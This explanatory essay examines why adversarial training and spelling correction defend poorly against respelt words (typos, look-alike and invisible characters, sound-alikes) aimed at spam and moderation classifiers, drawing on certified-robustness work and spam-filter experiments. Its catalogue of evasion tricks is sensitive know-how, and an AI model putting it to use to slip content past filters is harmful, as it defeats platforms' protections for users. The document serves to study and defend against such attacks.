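# Why adversarial training and spelling correction struggle against character-variant text attacks

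## Character variants and the two defences

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing. A spam filter marks messages as spam or not spam, a toxicity detector flags insults and threats, and a moderation model picks out posts for a platform to hide or send to a human reviewer. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on examples labelled by people. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) surveys their use on social media to identify rumours, satire, clickbait and spam, hate speech, misinformation and sentiment.

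Writers who want to get a message past a classifier could rephrase all of it, but it is often easier to respell the few words that would get it flagged. The recipient must still be able to read the result.

Published classifiers for text-message spam report catching more than 99% of spam while wrongly flagging less than 1% of legitimate messages. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested the filtering that phone owners actually get. They sent messages to phones running three filtering apps, using a newly registered SIM card so that no filter could judge the sender by its history. They also tested online spam-checking services and openly available models. Every system missed more than 5% of the spam and was vulnerable to altered spellings. The team used only alterations that they had confirmed would survive delivery over a real phone network.

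### The variant families

A character variant is a word respelled by adding, dropping, swapping or replacing characters in a way that a reader can still understand. Variants made by the same mechanism form a family. The word "doctor" can illustrate the main families.

| Family | "doctor" becomes | What changed | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | doctro | Two neighbouring letters changed places | 2 |
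| Look-alike character | dоctor | The first "o" is a Cyrillic letter with its own computer code | 1 |
| Invisible character | doc·tor | A character of zero width, shown here as a dot, sits inside the word | 1 |
| Sound-alike | docter | The spelling changed and the pronunciation did not | 1 |
| Changed spacing | doc tor | A space splits the word | 1 |

The last column gives the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is one edit away from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" and two away from "Haloo". Swapping two characters counts as two edits because the definition has no swap operation. Edit distance measures only the size of a change,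 so four quite different tricks in the table all score 1.

Eger and Benz (2020) give a longer catalogue in *From Hero to Zéroe*, where they apply ten kinds of alteration to the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless", including removing the vowels, inserting punctuation marks and shuffling the inner letters of each word. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgment. "Docter" could be a slip of memory or a deliberate sound-alike, and the natural typing errors that Eger and Benz took from Wikipedia's edit history include phonetic mistakes. The result of any test on an "unseen" family therefore depends on how the tester separated the families.

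### Why a small change can matter so much

Most language models process text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers (a vector) for each one. In byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, an algorithm starts from single symbols and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text until the vocabulary is full (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). As a result, the tokeniser keeps frequent words whole and splits rare strings into several tokens.

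The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". A human reader sees a misspelling of the same word, but the model gets two vectors, neither of them the vector for "doctor". It can recover the meaning only from the context and from what it learned about those pieces elsewhere, which may be very little. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" typed with a third "s", which produces the token "sembly", so rare that the model has hardly been trained on it. Even when a word is spelled correctly, the model has to learn that many different tokens refer to it. Rabe and Clymo (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, count 22 distinct tokens across a short list of ways to write "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and surrounding symbols.

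Look-alikes and inserted symbols disrupt the tokeniser more than most typos do, because they introduce characters that rarely occur inside the word. Eger and Benz found these two among the most damaging alterations for RoBERTa, a widely used model of the time. They attributed part of the damage to unknown characters and to the increase in tokens, which can push the end of a text past the model's length limit. Later measurements, on normalisation, link token growth directly to lost answers. Some tokenisers avoid this fragmentation, such as that of ByT5, which works on single bytes and receives "doctro" as the same six bytes as "doctor" in a slightly different order.

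Models can also fail when a character change doesn't break a word into several tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models got it wrong, although each word has its own token.

A strange token sequence doesn't always do much harm. The 14 models were identical except for their tokenisers, and with English look-alikes they lost on average 11% of their accuracy on easy multiple-choice questions. With invisible characters, they lost 24% in Farsi and, on average, nothing in Chinese. Nobody chose these alterations to defeat a particular model, so the figures describe the effect of messy text rather than a deliberate attack. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that typing errors harm larger models less, but still harm them. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2024 translation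 test in which GPT-4 was almost as resilient to misspellings as humans. A model can evidently learn to recognise a variant after enough exposure to similar ones, and adversarial training deliberately provides that exposure.

### Adversarial training

In the simple form of adversarial training, the builder makes altered copies of the labelled training texts using one or more variant families, gives each copy the label of its original, and trains the classifier on originals and copies together. "See the doctor today" and "See the docter today" then both carry the label "not spam", and training adjusts the model until it tends to classify both the same way. Eger and Benz made their copies at three strengths, aimed at 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text, and mixed them in roughly equal shares.

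Copies made at random are mostly easy ones. The worst-case form trains on the altered copy that hurts the model most. It comes from work on images, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Written for text, it reads:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over x′ ∈ A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a text and y its correct label. D is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E is the average over it. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the builder allows for, and x′ is one member of it. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters θ gives the correct label y a lower probability on x′. The formula works from the inside out: for each text, find the allowed version with the largest loss, average these worst losses over all texts,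 and choose the θ that makes the average as small as possible. (In the image version the attacker adds a small quantity to each pixel. Letters cannot be added to in this way, hence the choice from a set.)

For text, A(x) is usually every string within k edits of x. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) sets the goal that the classifier score the correct label above every other label on all of these strings. Unless k is very small, there are too many strings to check them all, so training programs search the set instead. The search by Abad Rocamora and colleagues makes the most damaging single edit it can find, then looks for the next. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) hardens the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. It saves time by trying a fixed number of alterations per sentence.

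Adversarial training offers a conditional guarantee. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every allowed alteration, no allowed alteration can fool the model. The condition is demanding because a search can miss the worst variant and so underestimate the highest loss. The guarantee also covers only alterations in A(x). The k-edit set depends on an alphabet, and in their attack experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use only characters that already occur in each dataset. Replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о" takes one edit, but the result falls outside the set if the dataset has no Cyrillic.

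The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) also says that the simple form of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. It may still work against them, because neural networks often do well on inputs unlike those they trained on. Only experiments can show whether they do so here.

### Spelling correction and normalisation

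Spelling correction leaves the classifier alone and repairs its input. For each suspicious string s, the corrector looks for the word w that the writer most probably meant. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given s is P(w) × P(s | w) / P(s). The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can drop it and choose

the w that maximises P(w) × P(s | w).

P(w) is the probability of the word w, estimated from its frequency or the surrounding sentence. P(s | w) is the probability that someone who means w produces the string s, estimated from a model of how people misspell.

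A spelling corrector might have to choose between "doctor" and "docker" for the string "docter". In this example, with invented probabilities, P("doctor") is 0.0001 and P("docker") is 0.000005. People who mean "doctor" write "docter" with probability 0.002, and people who mean "docker" do so with probability 0.0005. The products are 0.0000002 for "doctor" and 0.0000000025 for "docker", so the corrector chooses "doctor", whose product is 80 times larger. On a forum for software engineers, where Docker is a common tool, P("docker") might be 0.001. Its product would then be 0.0000005, and the corrector would choose "docker".

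Suppose the string is "dоctor" with a Cyrillic "о", and the corrector's builder estimated P(s | w) only from a sample of typing errors, none of which included that letter. Unless the builder reserved some probability for unseen errors, P(s | w) is zero for every word in the dictionary, so every product is zero and the formula cannot rank the words. Modern correctors replace the two probability tables with a neural network that reads the whole sentence, but the network is still trained on a particular collection of errors.

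Normalisation resembles spelling correction, but it uses fixed rules to map many character codes to one standard form, rather than probabilities or guesses about the intended word. The usual rules come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. For example, "É" can be one code or an "E" followed by a separate accent mark. The form called NFC joins the two parts where it can, and NFD splits them. NFKC also replaces many styled characters with plain ones, such as a superscript 2 with an ordinary 2. Developers can add other rules, such as deleting zero-width characters.

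A rule of that last kind restores "doc·tor" every time but does nothing for "docter", whose letters are already in standard form. Even NFKC doesn't turn a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. That takes a separate table of look-alikes. Many models skip Unicode normalisation. Of the 14 tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, 10 apply none, and only 2 remove or standardise zero-width characters.

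### Static defences and how to test them

A defence is static if its training data, rules or dictionary are fixed before an attack and do not change in response to it. All three methods are static in their usual form. If a team retrains each week on the variants that got through, its defence is no longer static, even if the training method is the same.

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that are misclassified after the attack. If a filter gets 900 of 1,000 messages right and respelling makes it fail on 270 of those 900, the rate is 30%. The 100 messages it originally got wrong do not count. The *TokSuite* figures above instead show the relative drop in accuracy, which is the accuracy before the alteration minus the accuracy after it, divided by the accuracy before. In this measure, answers that the alteration corrects offset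 answers that it spoils, so the result is negative if it corrects more than it spoils.

Either number means little without the test conditions. Training and testing on the same family gives what Eger and Benz call an unrealistic upper bound, since the defender would have to know the type of attack in advance. As an alternative, they train on every family except one and test on that one. A held-out family is one that the builder deliberately keeps out of the defence and uses only for testing.

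Held-out tests are still limited because their variants take no account of the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and chooses variants accordingly. Alsmadi and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only submit texts and see the output. Both can adapt, though black-box attackers must do so by trial and error. Eger and Benz alter randomly chosen words, so a good score against their alterations is weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

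The claim is that static defences cover only the variants their builders knew. "Knew" can refer to the exact respellings in the training data or to the families they came from, and Salman and colleagues argue for the second reading. Adversarial training protected their spam filters almost as well against new variants of a similar kind, but left a large gap against look-alike characters. Theory can address the claim through the number of variants a builder would have to cover and the order in which attacker and defender move. Controlled experiments with held-out families can show how well a defence works beyond its training material. Benchmarks test many models on the same fixed collection of variants, usually without an adaptive attacker. Only observation of real users and platforms can show which respellings people invent to get past a filter.

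## Theory: how many variants there are and who moves last

Words have more respellings than anyone could put into a training set or a dictionary, so an attacker can always find one that the builder never saw. This is the simplest argument that adversarial training and spelling correction struggle against character variants, and one can calculate the numbers behind it. But a defence may still handle a respelling it never saw, so the number of respellings isn't enough to establish that it fails.

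### Counting the strings

Abad Rocamora and colleagues write the set of strings within k edits of a text S as

Sₖ(S, Γ) = { S′ : d(S, S′) ≤ k }

Here Γ is the alphabet, S′ is any string of characters from it, and d is the edit distance. They call a classifier k-robust at S if it gives every string in this set the same label as S. For a text of n characters and an alphabet of m characters, they bound the size of the set:

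(mᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (m − 1) ≤ |Sₖ| ≤ (m + 1)ᵏ × (2(n + k) − 1)ᵏ

Adding an empty slot before, between and after the letters of an n-letter string gives 2n + 1 places. Each edit puts either a letter or a blank in one place. A letter in a slot is an insertion, a letter over another letter is a replacement, and a blank over a letter is a deletion. With an alphabet of m letters, that allows (m + 1)(2n + 1) single edits. This is an upper bound on the number of variants because some edits produce the same string.

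For "hello" and the 26 letters of the English alphabet, the bounds for one edit are 27 and 297. The exact number is easy to count by hand:

- Deletions give 4 strings, because dropping either "l" leaves "helo".
- Replacements give 125, since each of the five letters has 25 alternatives.
- Insertions give 151. There are six places for 26 letters, which makes 156 combinations, but five of them repeat another (an extra "h" before the "h" looks the same as one after it).
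- "hello" itself is the last member.

That makes 281. With two edits the bounds are 703 and 123,201, and inserting two letters alone produces 13,301 strings. Whole texts have many more variants. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* reports up to 33,742 neighbours at one edit for a film-review sentence and up to 85,686 for a news item. An earlier method allowed only replacements by a neighbouring key on an English keyboard, which gave at most 206 and 722 neighbours on the same two datasets. Most of the variants therefore exist because of the edits the builder decides to allow.

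The set is also a poor match for what a reader would accept. For example, "cello" is a different word from "hello" though only one edit away, while "h e l l o" is four edits away and still easy to read.

Look-alikes make the count grow even faster. If every letter has five look-alikes, a writer has six choices for each letter of a ten-letter word such as "strawberry", which gives 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 spellings. Only 51 of these, including the original, are within one edit of the correct spelling.

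A table with 130 rows, five for each letter of the alphabet, undoes all 60 million variants, along with those of every other word in the language. Whoever builds it doesn't need to have seen any of the respelt words. A spelling corrector that picks the nearest dictionary word covers most of the 281 neighbours of "hello" with one dictionary entry. A neural network could in principle learn something similar. For instance, it could learn from one word that a Cyrillic "о" behaves like a Latin "o", and apply this to words it has only seen spelled normally. A defence that lists variants fails because there are too many of them, but few defences work that way.

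### Closed and open families

What matters more than the size of a family is whether a builder can write down the substitutions behind it. A family is closed if a finite list, available before deployment, contains every substitution that its members use. Invisible characters are an example, since Unicode has a limited number of them. So are look-alikes, provided that the attacker keeps to a published table. A family is open if writers can keep adding substitutions. Sound-alikes are open, and so are conventions such as writing "8" for the sound "ate" in "gr8". A reader who has never met that one can work it out by saying it aloud, while a table from before the convention has no row for it. (The variation graph for Chinese, which comes up with the benchmarks, is an attempt to write part of such a family down.)

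A family is closed only relative to a particular list, and the attacker doesn't have to use the builder's list. New versions of Unicode add characters, and two people can disagree about whether a rare symbol looks enough like an "a" to count. Bouri and Saoud (2025) make this complaint about synonyms in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, writing that most defences with mathematical guarantees assume access to the attacker's set of synonyms, although nothing restricts attackers to it. The assumption is hard to avoid altogether because, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody can define robustness formally without first defining which changes to the input are admissible.

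### When two words share a variant

A defence that recognises a variant may still be unable to identify the original word. "Fom" is one deletion away from both "from" and "form". If two words are at most 2k edits apart, some string lies within k edits of both, such as one halfway along the shortest series of edits between them. A corrector that looks at one word at a time can therefore undo every change of up to k edits only if all the words in its dictionary are at least 2k + 1 edits apart. For a single edit, that means a distance of three. English falls far short of this, with words such as "cat", "cot" and "cut" only one edit apart.

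The surrounding words usually help identify the intended word. In "a letter fom my doctor", only "from" makes sense. In "we saw a *oat by the river", both "boat" and "goat" make sense, but the reader can't tell which was meant either, so this respelling is not a character variant in the sense used here. Whenever the reader can resolve the word from the text alone, the corrector has the same information and could in principle resolve it too. The hard cases are those where the reader knows something that isn't in the text, such as who sent the message, what came before it, or what a word means within a particular group.

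A corrector can also pass both readings to the classifier, and the platform can act on the more suspicious one. This does no harm when the readings are "goats" and "boats", but if one is an insult and the other an everyday word, the platform will flag some innocent people. Platforms will differ in how many of these false alarms they tolerate.

### The arms race as five premises

The counting argument ignores that attackers look for variants that work rather than picking at random. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spammers and filter builders as playing a "never-ending game". Early filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. The builders changed their filters to detect these tricks, and the spammers moved on to others.

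An argument from this history to the failure of static defences needs five premises, and each of them could turn out to be false:

1. *New variants are cheap to make.* Evidence against this would be attackers who run out of working variants, or who spend more on finding one than a delivered message earns them.
2. *Readers still understand them.* One could show people the variants that got through a filter, without the originals, and find that they can't recover the words.
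3. *The defence does not generalise to them.* A defence that did as well on held-out families as on the families in its training data would refute this.
4. *The attacker can learn what works.* This would be wrong if attackers with realistic access to a filter did no better than people who respell at random.
5. *The defender updates more slowly, or at greater cost.* Platform records could show the opposite, for instance if new variants stopped working within hours and each update cost less than the attackers' search.

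Once a defence covers the obvious look-alikes, the attacker has to use odder ones, which are harder to read, and at some point the recipient gives up. A defence could therefore succeed while covering only part of a family of variants, if the ones it misses are too hard to read to be useful to the attacker. Tests that report only how often a respelling fools the model can't show this, because they don't measure whether people can still read the text.

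Researchers disagree about generalisation. Bouri and Saoud think spell checkers can often handle character-level changes, so they work on synonyms instead. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attacks on spelling correctors, discussed with the experiments below, are evidence against this view.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called that unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough to construct attacks. They gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of the message, and showed that the algorithms work on real spam data. Because the attacker doesn't need perfect knowledge, the premise is more plausible, but this doesn't settle the matter for neural networks, whose decisions don't reduce to a list of weights.

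The last premise is true of a static defence by definition, because its builder never updates it. The argument that static defences fail therefore depends only on the other four. The relative speed and cost of updates matter to whether regular retraining would protect the defender, which is a separate question.

The premises can also all hold for one family of variants and fail for another. Invisible characters take very little effort to insert and readers don't notice them, so they satisfy the premises about effort and readability better than any other family. Yet a rule that deletes all of them stops these attacks for as long as its list is complete.

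### The game between spammer and filter

Dalvi and colleagues turned the arms race into a game with costs on both sides. The spammer has a message x and can send an altered version A(x) instead. The expected payoff to the spammer is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) × [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The sum runs over all messages x with their true classes y, each weighted by its probability P(x, y). C is the filter, so C(A(x)) is the label that the altered message gets. U_A(C(A(x)), y) inside the brackets is what that label is worth to the spammer, and W is the cost of the alteration. The spammer can alter only the spam, so A(x) = x for legitimate mail. The filter's builder has a matching formula, with rewards for correct labels, penalties for wrong ones, and the cost of measuring the features the filter uses.

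A rational spammer alters a message only if the cheapest alteration that gets it past the filter costs less than the spammer gains by getting it through. W can include the loss of readability. The paper notes that a spammer won't change an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

The filter in the paper is naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. Each word has a score for how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter flags a message if the scores add up to more than a threshold. The spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the sum down to the threshold. The builder can respond with an adversary-aware filter, which works backwards from each incoming message x′ and adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into x′. If there are many such originals, x′ is suspicious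 even though its words look innocent.

A game theorist would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that an equilibrium always exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. But to calculate it, both sides need to know the exact probability of every possible message. In the general case, the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they call highly unrealistic here. So they instead studied a sequence of moves in which the builder trains a filter on unaltered mail, the spammer responds to it, and the builder responds to the spammer.

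The experiment used 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the plain filter missed all 481. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

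A static defence is this game without the builder's second move, and on that mailing list it produced a filter that caught nothing. But the spammer altered whole words, and naive Bayes is much easier to manipulate than a modern classifier. The builder cut misses from 481 to 93 knowing which alterations the spammer could make and the penalty for each. The experiment therefore shows what a defender can do about a known kind of manipulation, but doesn't test a defence against a spammer who invents a new kind.

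The paper also ran the version with added words for many rounds, and the two sides never settled. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, and the next filter learns from this spam that the words are no longer a good sign. The spammer then switches to other words, so the filter after that sees the original ones mostly in legitimate mail and treats them as a good sign again, which lets the spammer reuse them. The filter's success alternated between two values instead of declining, and neither side won. Part of this may be an artefact, since each new filter learned only from the latest round's mail. Keeping the old spam in the training data might make a filter less likely to lose what earlier filters had learned.

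In the worst-case formula for adversarial training, as in a static defence, the builder first chooses the parameters θ and the attacker then chooses the most damaging x′. The attacker has perfect knowledge but must choose x′ from A(x), a set the builder defined.

### Testing against an attacker who moves last

A test should let the attacker move last if real attackers do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts an attack as adaptive only if it is designed after the defence is completely specified. If the builder then changes the defence, the attack must account for the change. The paper also recommends counting the best attack for each input separately. If typing errors fool a filter on 30% of messages and look-alikes fool it on a different 30%, reporting only the best single attack gives a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can choose for each message succeeds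 on 60%.

By 2020 nearly all newly published defences included some adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed such a test, and broke all thirteen. They cut the accuracy of most to that of an undefended model. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own.

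All thirteen defences dealt with small numerical changes to inputs such as images, not respelt words, but the same lesson about testing applies. A failed attack may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough, so a fixed collection of misspellings can't establish that a filter is secure. One finding is that adversarial training won't make a model resist a stronger attack if the attack used in training often fails to find the damaging examples. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the tests had not established the worth of the thirteen ideas, not that the ideas are worthless.

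### Guarantees within an edit distance

Certificates offer a way out of this cycle of defences and better attacks, within limits. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer on a given text. *CluCERT* (2025) describes such guarantees as independent of any specific attack strategy, so they cover variants within the radius even if the builder has never seen them. In *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), the attacker moves last, with full knowledge of the model and the certification method and unlimited computing power, but still can't change the classifier's answer within the radius.

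One kind of certificate relies on a limit to how much each edit can change the classifier's scores. The margin of a text is the score of the correct label minus the score of the next best. If a single edit can never change the margin by more than G, known as a Lipschitz constant, then a text with margin g keeps its label for at least g/G edits, rounded down. With G = 1 and a margin of 2.7, two edits can lower the margin to 0.7 at worst, so the radius is 2. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* computes a bound on G for character-level convolutional networks, and keeps it at 1 by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant.

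The resulting guarantee covers every insertion, deletion and replacement of a character, and takes less than 0.02 seconds per text to compute. On news items, the classifier was provably right under any single edit for 38.80% of the texts and under any two edits for 13.93%. The proof misses some texts that withstand an edit. Testing every single edit, which took 29 seconds per text, showed that 62.07% withstood one. The method also lowers accuracy. On film-review sentences, the constrained network was 66.6% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training, which gave no certificates, and 55.7% for always giving the same answer. The method works better on long texts, and in a small sample of fake-news articles, 75.33% could still be certified at two edits.

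The other kind of certificate works by deleting words at random. To classify a message, the program makes perhaps a thousand copies, drops each word of each copy with a probability p such as 90%, classifies the copies and returns the most frequent label. The builder trains the classifier on such thinned-out texts beforehand. If an attacker has replaced r words, all r vanish from a copy with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original message. The share of copies with a given label can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. Inserted words vanish in the same way, and a word that the attacker deleted would often have vanished anyway, so random deletion is enough to protect against replacements, insertions and deletions.

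Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, derive the radius for any number of labels. If μ₁ is a lower bound on the share of the winning label and μ₂ an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, then

r = log_p( (2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2 ), rounded down.

With p = 0.9, a winner at 95% and a runner-up at 5%, the radius is 5 words. Even a unanimous result gives only 6. Deleting more words raises the radius, to 13 for a unanimous result at p = 0.95, but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence because the program estimates the shares from a sample of 4,000 further copies.

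In these experiments, one edit means changing one whole word between spaces, however the attacker respells it. A newly invented sound-alike counts as one edit, and so does a word made entirely of look-alikes. The certificate therefore covers even open families, as long as the attacker changes only a few words per message. This is the best theoretical answer to the claim that a static defence protects only against what its builder knew.

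It also refutes the counting argument, because a defense can cover a huge number of variants without checking each one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes more words from long texts than from short ones. In the version with tuned deletion rates, the median spam-dataset message had a certified region of more than 10⁷² altered texts. In malware detection, where the unit is a byte of a program, *RS-Del* certified 91% of files at a radius of 128 bytes with a few thousand runs of the model. Checking every alteration would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

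| Method | One edit is | Texts | Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* | a character | News items | At least 1 for 38.80% of texts | 74.80% |
| CERT-ED | a word | News items, 38 words on average | Median 2 | 93.33% |
| CERT-ED | a word | Film reviews, 231 words | Median 2 | 88.26% |
| CERT-ED | a word | Email with spam, 228 words | Median 6 | 97.81% |
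| AdaptDel, tuned | a word | Email with spam, 228 words | Mean 12.35 | 96.93% |
| AdaptDel, tuned | a word | Yelp reviews, 134 words | Mean 0.77 | 56.22% |

The spam results are good. The same model scored 98.02% on the email without any protection, so the larger radius lowered the score by about one percentage point. On the Yelp reviews, which have five possible ratings, the unprotected model scored 69.25%, and the average certificate covered a change of less than one word. Later work still uses the framework. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents the character-level method as the way to apply Lipschitz continuity to text, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) takes its bounds for text from CERT-ED.

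### Why the promise ends at the radius

Beyond the radius, the certificate guarantees neither success nor failure. The classifier may well remain correct, and *CluCERT* notes that measured robustness is often higher than the certified figure. But the attacker chooses how many words to respell. A radius of 12 words covers about 5% of a 228-word email, and a spammer can exceed it by respelling 30 words with little extra effort. Inserting spaces uses up the radius faster. Changing "Doctor" to "d o c t o r" takes one replacement and five insertions, so respelling that one word uses up the median CERT-ED certificate for the whole email.

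The mechanism also favours long texts whose label depends on many words. A spam message can lose nine words in ten and still read like spam. But if the label of a short insult depends on one word and p is 0.9, that word survives in only a tenth of the copies, and the classifier will probably get even the unaltered message wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar for the film reviews, where a single "not" can reverse the verdict. This sort of guarantee therefore has least to offer in moderating short posts, where one respelt word often matters most.

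Radii in different units are hard to convert into each other. The character-level certificate does not extend to tokenisers or to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that character edits disturbed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits at the same noise level, so a guarantee over a few tokens may cover very few typing errors. The certificates that *CluCERT* computes for large language models cover only token replacements. Huang and colleagues observe that inserting a single word voids guarantees of this kind.

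Edit distance is only a stand-in for meaning, a limitation that Huang and colleagues state for AdaptDel. A heavily respelt message can lie far outside the certified radius and remain readable, while a few edits inside the radius can change what a message says. Suppose a friendly email is certified as "not spam" with a radius of 6. An attacker could replace six of its words with a request for money and a bank account, and the classifier would still have to label it "not spam". For malware, Huang and colleagues reduce this problem with adjustable thresholds, which give the malicious class larger radii and the harmless class smaller ones. They reason that attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged.

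## Experiments on adversarial training with seen and unseen variants

Beyond the certified radius, we can only find out how well a classifier handles respelt words by testing it. Adversarial training suits such tests because the tester can choose which variant families to include in the training data. Salman and colleagues did this for text-message spam, training the same classifier with no altered messages, with two kinds of alteration, and with nine. Comparing the results makes it possible to distinguish alterations the classifier couldn't learn from those missing from its training data.

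### A spam filter trained on two attacks out of nine

They used about 67,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024, 39% of them spam. They kept 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages for testing, and drew 300 of those spam messages to respell. Their best classifier was a small version of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. After ordinary training, it labelled 99.33% of the unaltered test messages correctly. It also handled new wording well, catching 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024.

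Six of the nine attacks make visible changes. They insert a space into a word, delete a letter, add a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a similar digit or symbol ("0" for "o"), or replace the whole word with a related one. These six could alter only the 500 most common spam keywords, and could not alter links or phone numbers. All but the word replacement were limited to one character per keyword. The other three attacks are meant to be invisible to the reader. They insert zero-width characters, substitute look-alikes from other scripts, or add control characters that change the text's display order. Reordering did not survive being typed into a phone's messaging app, so the team reported results for that attack but excluded it from their claims about real spam.

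For the main experiment, they took 10% of the training spam and altered it using only two of the attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. They added the altered copies to the full training set and retrained BERT with the same settings as before, holding out the other seven attacks. They compared this model with the one trained on all nine. The table shows the share of altered spam that each model caught.

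| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine | Gap between the last two, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (in both training sets) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (in both training sets) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | −4.1 |
| Inserted space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
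| Similar digit or symbol | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues call this protection "class-bounded", meaning that training on one alteration protects against others with a similar mechanism, but much less against those that work differently. The model trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the yardstick on the five held-out attacks they put in the same class as inserted letters, but fell 19.8 points short on look-alikes. They attribute the larger gap to look-alikes being the only held-out attack to bring in letters from another script.

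The term describes the remaining gaps well, but I would not read it as saying that nothing crosses the boundary.

BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the spam in the five same-class attacks before it had seen any altered messages, so adversarial training could improve detection only slightly. Similarly, in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a set of predefined alterations barely changed the confidence of an undefended spam filter. For inserted spaces, training on all nine attacks added 4.6 points, and training on two added half as much, 2.3 points. For look-alikes, the gains were 58.2 and 38.4 points, so training on two attacks achieved about two thirds of the gain from training on all nine. By that measure, protection carried over better to look-alikes than to inserted spaces.

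A spammer cares that 20% of the spam with look-alikes still got through. The 38 points are more relevant to the claim that static defences cover only the variants their builders knew, and they are evidence against it.

However, those 38 points may have come from BERT learning that odd characters are themselves a sign of spam. The team made altered copies only of spam, so every training copy with an added invisible character was labeled "spam". Such a model would catch many look-alikes, but it would also flag a legitimate message that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. The team altered no legitimate messages, so their results can't rule this out.

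The classes are also debatable. Invisible characters and look-alikes both exploit how computers encode text, so someone else might have put them in one family. The same results would then show that training does not fully carry over *within* a family. Replacing a whole word, though, has little in common with inserting a letter. Including a family in training also doesn't guarantee that the model learns it, since the model trained on all nine attacks did no better on invisible characters than the one with ordinary training.

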